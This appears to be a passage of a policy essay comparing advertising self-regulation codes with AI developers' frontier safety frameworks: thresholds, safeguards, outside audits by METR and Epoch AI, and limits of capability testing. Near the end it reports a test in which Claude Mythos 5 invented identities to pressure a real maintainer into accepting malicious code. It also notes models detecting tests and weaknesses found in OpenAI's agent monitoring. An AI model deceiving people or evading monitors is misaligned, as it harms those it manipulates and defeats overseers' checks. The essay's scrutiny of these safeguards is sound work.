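The industry's record improved after outsiders began to publish its breaches. According to the Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, advertisements that broke the placement rules were seen more than 15 billion times by people under 21 between 2005 and 2012, and 96% of those viewings were on cable. Researchers then issued regular reports that named the programmes and brands involved. *The Potential Impact of a "No-Buy" list on Youth Exposure* (Ross, Brewer and Jernigan, 2016) also showed how companies could draw up lists of programmes and networks to avoid.

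Ross, Henehan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of monitoring youth exposure to alcohol advertising on cable television*, compared exposure in 2016–2019, when the reports were appearing, with the level predicted from the 2012–2015 trend. Young people's exposure to advertisements that broke the rules was 77% lower than predicted, their total exposure was 27% lower, and adults' exposure was 9% lower.

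Young people were leaving cable television faster than adults, which could account for some of the gap. But exposure to rule-breaking advertisements fell by 82% on the programmes named in the reports and by 53% on others, as one would expect if companies were reading the reports. The researchers were evaluating their own reports and had no unmonitored comparison group. *Harmful Marketing*, a 2025 review, also cites a study in which alcohol advertisements appeared more often between 2013 and 2018 during programmes that exceeded the limit. Such a count ignores how many people see each advertisement, so it can rise while exposure falls. Even so, the evaluation provides some of the best evidence in any of these industries that an outside tracker changed conduct.

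However, stricter compliance would do little more to reduce under-age exposure to alcohol advertising. *Too young to pour* reports that under-age viewers saw alcohol advertisements on cable television 28.5 billion times in 2017 and 2018, and that only 2.3% of those exposures broke the industry's rules.

In *Industry Self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017) reviewed research from many countries and found the same pattern, with young people's exposure growing over time even as compliance with audience limits improved. According to a summary of the review in *Alcohol marketing*, by Babor, Jernigan and Brookes, all 19 studies that evaluated a specific code and all 25 content analyses found content in the advertisements that could harm children or adolescents.

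None of this shows how the codes affect drinking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, found two that covered self-regulation. One found no evidence for or against it, and the other reached a negative conclusion that its evidence did not support.

### Does a law do better?

A law that defines children's advertising as the codes do tends to have the same result. From 2007 Britain's broadcasting regulator banned advertisements for unhealthy food during programmes that appealed particularly to under-16s. Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, found that broadcasters obeyed the rule almost completely, but that unhealthy food made up about the same share of the advertising children saw as before. Among viewers as a whole, its share rose.

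China has a similar problem with alcohol. *Estimated Exposure to Televised Alcohol Advertisements Among Children and Adolescents* found no alcohol advertisements on children's channels there, but many on the general channels that children also watch. Restricting advertisements to certain hours can fail in the same way if the restriction ends too early. *Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements* reports that Japan's alcohol companies strictly follow a voluntary rule against television advertisements before 6 pm, but Japanese teenagers typically watch with their families between 6 pm and 11 pm.

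Chile has tried both approaches. In 2016 it banned advertising aimed at children under 14 for foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, including on programmes where children made up more than 20% of the audience. Dillman Carpentier, Correa and colleagues (2020) estimated that exposure to television advertising for these foods then fell by 44% among preschool children and 58% among adolescents. Chile later banned all such advertising on television from 6 am to 10 pm, regardless of audience. In a 2023 follow-up, Dillman Carpentier and colleagues found that children's exposure was 73% lower than before the law.

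Chile had no comparison group, and children's viewing habits may also have changed. But the first stage used an audience limit, like the voluntary codes, and still produced a large fall. Its limit was lower than most of the codes' limits and applied to every company. It came with warning labels on packages and a ban on using cartoon characters to sell these foods, which closed a gap the codes leave open. Purchases of sugary drinks fell by about 24% after the law, according to Taillie and colleagues (2020), but the labels and the advertising ban began together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

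Britain adopted a time limit for food advertising in January 2026, when a law banned television advertisements for less healthy products before 9 pm and paid online advertisements for them at any hour. The law exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees and advertisements that promote a brand without showing an identifiable product. The industry's own code still applies to media outside the law, such as posters, and ASA's *Age restricted ads online*, guidance from the advertising regulator, sets the code's limit at an audience that is 25% under-16s. The law has been in force for less than a year, so there is not yet a full year of data to judge it by. The brand exemption deserves particular attention in any evaluation, because a fast-food chain can keep buying the same slots if it shows its logo instead of a product.

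## Have capability thresholds changed what AI companies do?

Most of the limits in AI developers' frontier safety frameworks describe what a model might enable someone to do, which is less definite than an audience figure. The developer tests its own model and then decides whether the description fits.

### One threshold, step by step

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It names four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research, especially AI research. The first is the simplest to follow from start to finish.

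The danger is that someone without specialist skills might use a model to produce a known weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, describes how the company tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Automated tests give the model questions and tasks, and experts probe it for dangerous advice. In uplift trials, people attempt part of the work with the model's help, and testers judge how much more the participants can do than the tools of 2023 allowed. Testers often use a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals would hide its capabilities.

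These tests produce measurements, such as a score or the number of critical errors in a plan, but deciding whether the help is "significant" requires judgement. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the objective tests that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them and had to rely more on opinion.

Anthropic's specialists write up the evidence and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. They need approval from both only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

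Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those in a package it calls ASL-3. The package includes classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the blocks and guards the model's weights against theft.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the capability threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not install the safeguards at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The current version has no such general rule. Anthropic now promises a delay only for models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else or strong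 evidence that all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards. Otherwise, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

The policy also lists Anthropic's plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. For new biological weapons, the company plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team should be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Few voluntary codes state so openly how far a member's plans fall short of what it thinks necessary.

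### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the company still based its approach on it. The framework has two levels. According to The Decoder, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the direction of the safeguards against misuse sensible but found it unclear how much assurance would be enough.

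Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" and, since April, has included "tracked" levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, an internal body must approve a safety case (a written argument that the model is safe enough) before broad release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the April version improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

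All three companies therefore assess their own work. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover outcomes. The chemical industry's auditors did much the same when they checked management systems and not pollution.

### The first safeguards against biological misuse

The best evidence that a threshold changed conduct comes from May 2025, when Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. In October 2024 the company had published a plan, which it called non-binding, for its future ASL-3 protections. The plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for repairing the system after someone finds a way around it.

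According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help the threshold describes. The framework required these safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was well short of the threshold.

A plan written months earlier and a rule that treated doubt as a reason for protection probably brought the safeguards forward. The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation also gives a company reason not to help someone make a weapon, but it explains the timing less well. The tests were inconclusive, and classifiers cost money and annoy customers when they block harmless questions, so a company that cared only about sales and liability could have waited for clearer evidence.

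On 14 May 2025, in the same month, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting round its classifiers, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the reason for the change or whether Anthropic was struggling to meet the standard.

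Anthropic had already changed other rules in ways that brought them closer to its practice. In October 2024 it disclosed several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. It had also run some tests that were not designed to establish the safety margin described in the old policy, and the new policy dropped the figure for that margin. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

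OpenAI took a similar step soon afterwards. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser by itself. The rating was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework required safeguards before release, and OpenAI applied them.

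Anthropic credits its own policy with influencing other companies, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months and some companies built similar classifiers. This fits Karnofsky's "race to the top", but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies with similar models faced the same danger and similar legal risks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. There were about 150, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

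This was a much bigger sacrifice than adding a classifier, and the framework did not require it. Anthropic says in a footnote to its system card that the decision did not stem from the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks.

The staff and habits that Anthropic built to test for biological dangers may have helped it recognise this one, which would count in the framework's favour. But the company restrained itself most where no threshold applied, so a threshold was evidently not necessary. Anthropic also had other motives, since attacks carried out with its model could have brought lawsuits and a conflict with the government, while limiting access made the model look impressive and gave the company close ties with important customers. The case does ease one worry about indicators, that a company will neglect whatever its thresholds leave out.

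Anthropic's compliance with the policy's publication rules is in dispute. The policy required it to discuss the risks of any significantly more capable model when it deployed that model publicly. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that this was too late, because some partners seem to have had the model earlier. The dispute depends on whether access for partners counts as public deployment. Under the policy, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer settles such questions, so the company decides whether it complied.

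Two months later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class in two forms (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Selected organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, and everyone else got Fable 5, which passes questions on certain topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had set the safeguards cautiously, so they would catch some harmless requests.

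Anthropic's policy required strong protection against biological misuse but not against cyberattacks. In both areas, the safeguards also helped the company commercially by letting it sell a model it might otherwise have had to hold back. Fable's classifiers also reacted to requests for help in developing frontier models, which protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

Even so, the safeguards measurably reduced performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower than the otherwise identical Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks. The score was lower because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. A company that wanted only to look careful would be unlikely to accept a worse score in its own results table.

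*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut the number of these biology blocks, by about 85% in August, to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. That figure alone does not show whether protection became weaker. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. If the 150 include all 50 dangerous requests, Anthropic has removed only false alarms, but if they include only 30 of them, the other 20 now get through.

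Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned in July. None of the threshold decisions described here had placed a comparable burden on the company.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

By 2026 Anthropic's models had come close to the higher thresholds, and the company was less certain whether they had crossed them. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised a few months earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but thought that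 the process behind that decision was breaking down.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower biology threshold, for known weapons, but not the higher one, for new weapons. In September it reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, holding the second "with some uncertainty", and also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In each case the policy required ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already had, so the verdicts kept existing safeguards in place and did not force the company to build new ones.

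The higher threshold changed during the year. In April it covered any model that could "significantly help" teams with moderate resources and expert support to develop weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description just by making such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. The version in force since 26 May covers only models that can replace the rare experts a weapons team would otherwise need to recruit.

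The threshold's old wording was poor because it would have covered almost any useful research tool, and the new wording describes the danger better. But Anthropic rewrote the threshold after its own model had arguably met it, whereas food companies set their audience limits before they bought advertising slots. The new threshold is also harder to meet.

The threshold for automating AI research has also changed twice since February, in April and July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

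In July Anthropic added that, to meet the threshold, AI must raise the pace of progress above its past level, not merely stop it from falling. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, and AI restores it to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate people could have achieved alone, but the threshold is still an 81-fold gain a year. Anthropic made this change because it wants to detect a runaway acceleration rather than a steady pace.

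In early November the testing organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly. Both METR and Anthropic could be right if METR's factor compares present progress with what people would achieve without AI. But a reader who remembers the threshold as "double the rate of progress" and sees 1.9 could reasonably expect Anthropic to say more than that the threshold is still some way off.

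Mowshowitz accepted the verdict on biology. In the biology test, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research scenarios. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have crossed the threshold. Without such a number, a company can take many measurements and still choose either verdict.

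### The rules on rivals and pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed what they promise to do if competitors are less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A news report, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), linked the clause to growing pressure to release models quickly.

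The same update removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. The earlier text set a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society's need to respond to such risks did not excuse the company from responding too.

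Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised since 2023, according to GovAI, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with the arrangement described above.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Test results had been too ambiguous to show that a model had definitely crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly. The higher levels might also require protections that no company can provide alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

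Anthropic's central argument is that a careful developer's pause could make the world less safe by letting careless ones take its place. Whether it does depends on how much riskier the other developers are and how many of its customers they take over. Suppose three developers have equal shares of the market. The careful one's share adds 1 unit of risk and each of the others adds 3, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses and the others take over all its customers, the total rises to 9, so Anthropic is right on these numbers.

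But the careful developer may also push its rivals to hurry. If this pressure raises the risk from each rival's share from 3 units to 5, the total with all three in the race is 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, and a pause that removed the pressure would lower it to 9. The total would be the same with or without a pause if the pressure raised each rival's risk only to 4 units. Nobody has measured this effect, so neither side can settle the argument with evidence.

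Many critics think the effect is large. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken them again. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned. He said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

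Other objections do not depend on the race. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises on which people had based important decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. She says the company has now dropped its "veneer of safety".

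### What can be inferred without a comparison group?

Researchers can't use difference-in-differences to estimate the effects of these frameworks, because there are few leading developers, most of them adopted frameworks within a short period, and each watches what the others do. Researchers have to rely on weaker kinds of evidence instead.

One sign that a framework changes behaviour is that a company announces a costly step and later takes it when its stated condition arises, as Anthropic did with the ASL-3 safeguards. This doesn't prove that the framework caused the step, since a company may publish plans it would have carried out anyway, as many companies seem to do with net zero pledges. But the precautionary timing and Karnofsky's account of how teams with other priorities came to work on the classifiers both suggest that the framework had an effect. The threshold for known weapons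 probably brought safeguards forward, perhaps by months.

Anthropic had a capability threshold for biology and none for cyberattacks, yet it imposed strong safeguards against both. This suggests that the biology safeguards would eventually have come without a threshold. But Mythos Preview had found flaws in real software, which made the cyber danger easier to demonstrate, so the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion offers a cleaner test, which the company could run using its own records. If its work on persuasion has since declined while its work on biology has grown, the framework probably affects where the company puts its effort.

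The changes to the rules are also evidence. Anthropic built a safeguard it could afford when its framework called for one, but when the framework looked likely to require a pause, the company rewrote it first. If the accident study is right, the chemical industry's code showed a similar pattern, with members improving where it was cheap and in their own interest.

This record best fits the view that a code's effect depends on what backs it. The optimists are right about the classifiers, which changed what users could get from a model and placed some burden on the company. But they expected thresholds to hold when they became burdensome, and the most burdensome one did not. The critics are right about the higher thresholds, but they go too far in calling the whole exercise a matter of reporting. A company interested only in appearances could have kept its promise to pause and quietly judged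 that no model had ever triggered it. Anthropic announced the change and published the old text beside the new, which is more than most companies do when they abandon a climate target.

The conclusion is tentative because a prudent company would do almost everything in the record anyway to protect its business. The best evidence would come from a case where the framework requires something against the company's commercial interests. Anthropic's policy still contains one such promise, to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company is clearly in the lead. But Anthropic itself judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether a rival is close behind, and if rivals stay close, it may never have to delay a model.

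## Can outsiders check a capability measurement?

Researchers needed the government's toxic release inventory to compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, and the forest studies relied on satellites. The inventory has faults, but the law specifies what plants must report, and non-members have to report too. Satellites can photograph a forest without the owner's consent. AI has no equivalent of either source. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they see little of what happens before that unless the company gives them access.

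### Substitutes for an inventory

Tests of public models come closest. Anyone can buy access to models from several companies, give them the same tasks and compare the results. But companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and leaving these out can change the picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its earlier pace. In his view, the figures for unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

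A record of computing power would be more like the chemical inventory. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used and the type of work, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing power, or 20% if the company is slowing down. They think that companies could evade the basic version but that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

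Such a log would at least replace guesswork. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. The log would be a process indicator, and a company could therefore report the same number of chip-hours next year and produce a much more dangerous model.

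### Access on the company's terms

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

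Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the results, and METR was allowed to say that information had been removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers therefore get METR's judgement without much of the evidence for it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. Forest auditors who depend on their clients' fees face a similar problem.

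Outside reviewers can still catch mistakes that don't show up in a test score. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the company's evidence inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests.

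### What incident reports add

Incident reports are outcome indicators because they record what a model did outside a written test. Bot Mutiny reports that, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. A written test could not have shown as convincingly that a model would do this.

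The number of incidents is harder to interpret. A company that watches its AI agents closely will find more misconduct than one that doesn't, just as chemical companies that measured their emissions carefully may have looked dirtier. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents when they spent three weeks probing it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. Some incidents may have gone unnoticed before then. For a danger such as a biological weapon, the first serious incident would come too late to serve as a warning.

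### How hard the testers try

A capability threshold concerns what people could do with a model. A test is only indirect evidence of that, partly because the score depends on how hard testers try to draw out the ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high effort, because better prompts, tools and supporting software can raise a score without changing the model.

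A capability score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of many hacking tests. Some use the average success rate of a single attempt, while one of OpenAI's counts whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task each time scores 20% under the first rule and 93% under the second (1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93). The second figure better describes the chances of a criminal who can keep trying.

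Testers can prove that a model has an ability by eliciting it, but failing to elicit it doesn't prove that the model lacks it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary from 2024, warned that outside testers with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later draw out with more time and better techniques. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use.

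This is a problem for frontier safety frameworks, which need evidence of what a model cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by setting an upper limit on its risk. A test can no longer provide that limit once a model gets nearly full marks on it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

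### Where the pass mark lies

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its framework counts as a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

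METR itself estimates that Anthropic's recent pace is 1.9 times its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This compares the company with its own past, not with what people would have achieved without AI, so a difference in baseline cannot explain why the figure seems so close to a threshold that Anthropic says it has not crossed. But the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, which METR guesses is about 80% of the total. On the simplest reading, AI alone then raised the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 at the top, so the evidence is compatible with Anthropic either having crossed the threshold or not.

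METR got a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, when it analysed the data in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

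### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The connection between test scores and real harm is also uncertain. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helped beginners do laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, describes a similar design in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

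The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

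The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the questions in standard tests, so the model receives a precise request, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

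AI may still have helped the participants in the trial. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which the pass-or-fail measure did not capture. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

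So few people completed the core tasks that the main comparison was weak. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models tested are also more than a year old. The result is good evidence that test scores can overstate how much AI helps beginners in practice, but poor evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help them.

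### An outside check on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in finding software flaws and in exploiting them. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI, a research group, collected the public evidence and considered the two claims separately.

One index combined about fifteen tests of the ability to exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

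No suitable test existed for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI used records of flaws reported in practice. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. More searching alone could explain this rise, without any improvement in the model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for such searches. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program on which people had already used other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

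Epoch AI therefore confirmed the claim about exploiting flaws but did not settle how large the other gain was. This is more useful than a simple verdict on whether the company had exaggerated. But the review relied on data from others, including some scores that the companies had reported themselves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, based on the government's AI Security Institute's own tests, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with several steps. These results do not measure damage, which also depends on the people involved. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that results in practice may depend on how well people direct the model and check its work.

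### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2's biology abilities, but he doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The record on cyber abilities supports him. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then well exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who reported METR's tests of abilities relevant to AI research, also concluded that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

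OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before developers teach it to act as an assistant. In November OpenAI published this figure for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

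In Anthropic's reply, a paper of 4 December, Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic fears that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Holmström and Milgrom would expect the same of any measure that counts one task and omits another.

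Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss is also difficult for outsiders to compare, because companies use different data and divide text into different units. Companies could also game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still consider loss harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe.

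Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures for the company: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, check these figures and report incidents. This would come closer to an inventory than anything that exists now, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

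### Few companies, fast change and rare disasters

The small number of leading developers makes self-regulation easier, as it did in nuclear power, because each can watch the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how this might work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He also accepts that commercial competition works against this. In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence, and that even its best practices are inadequate.

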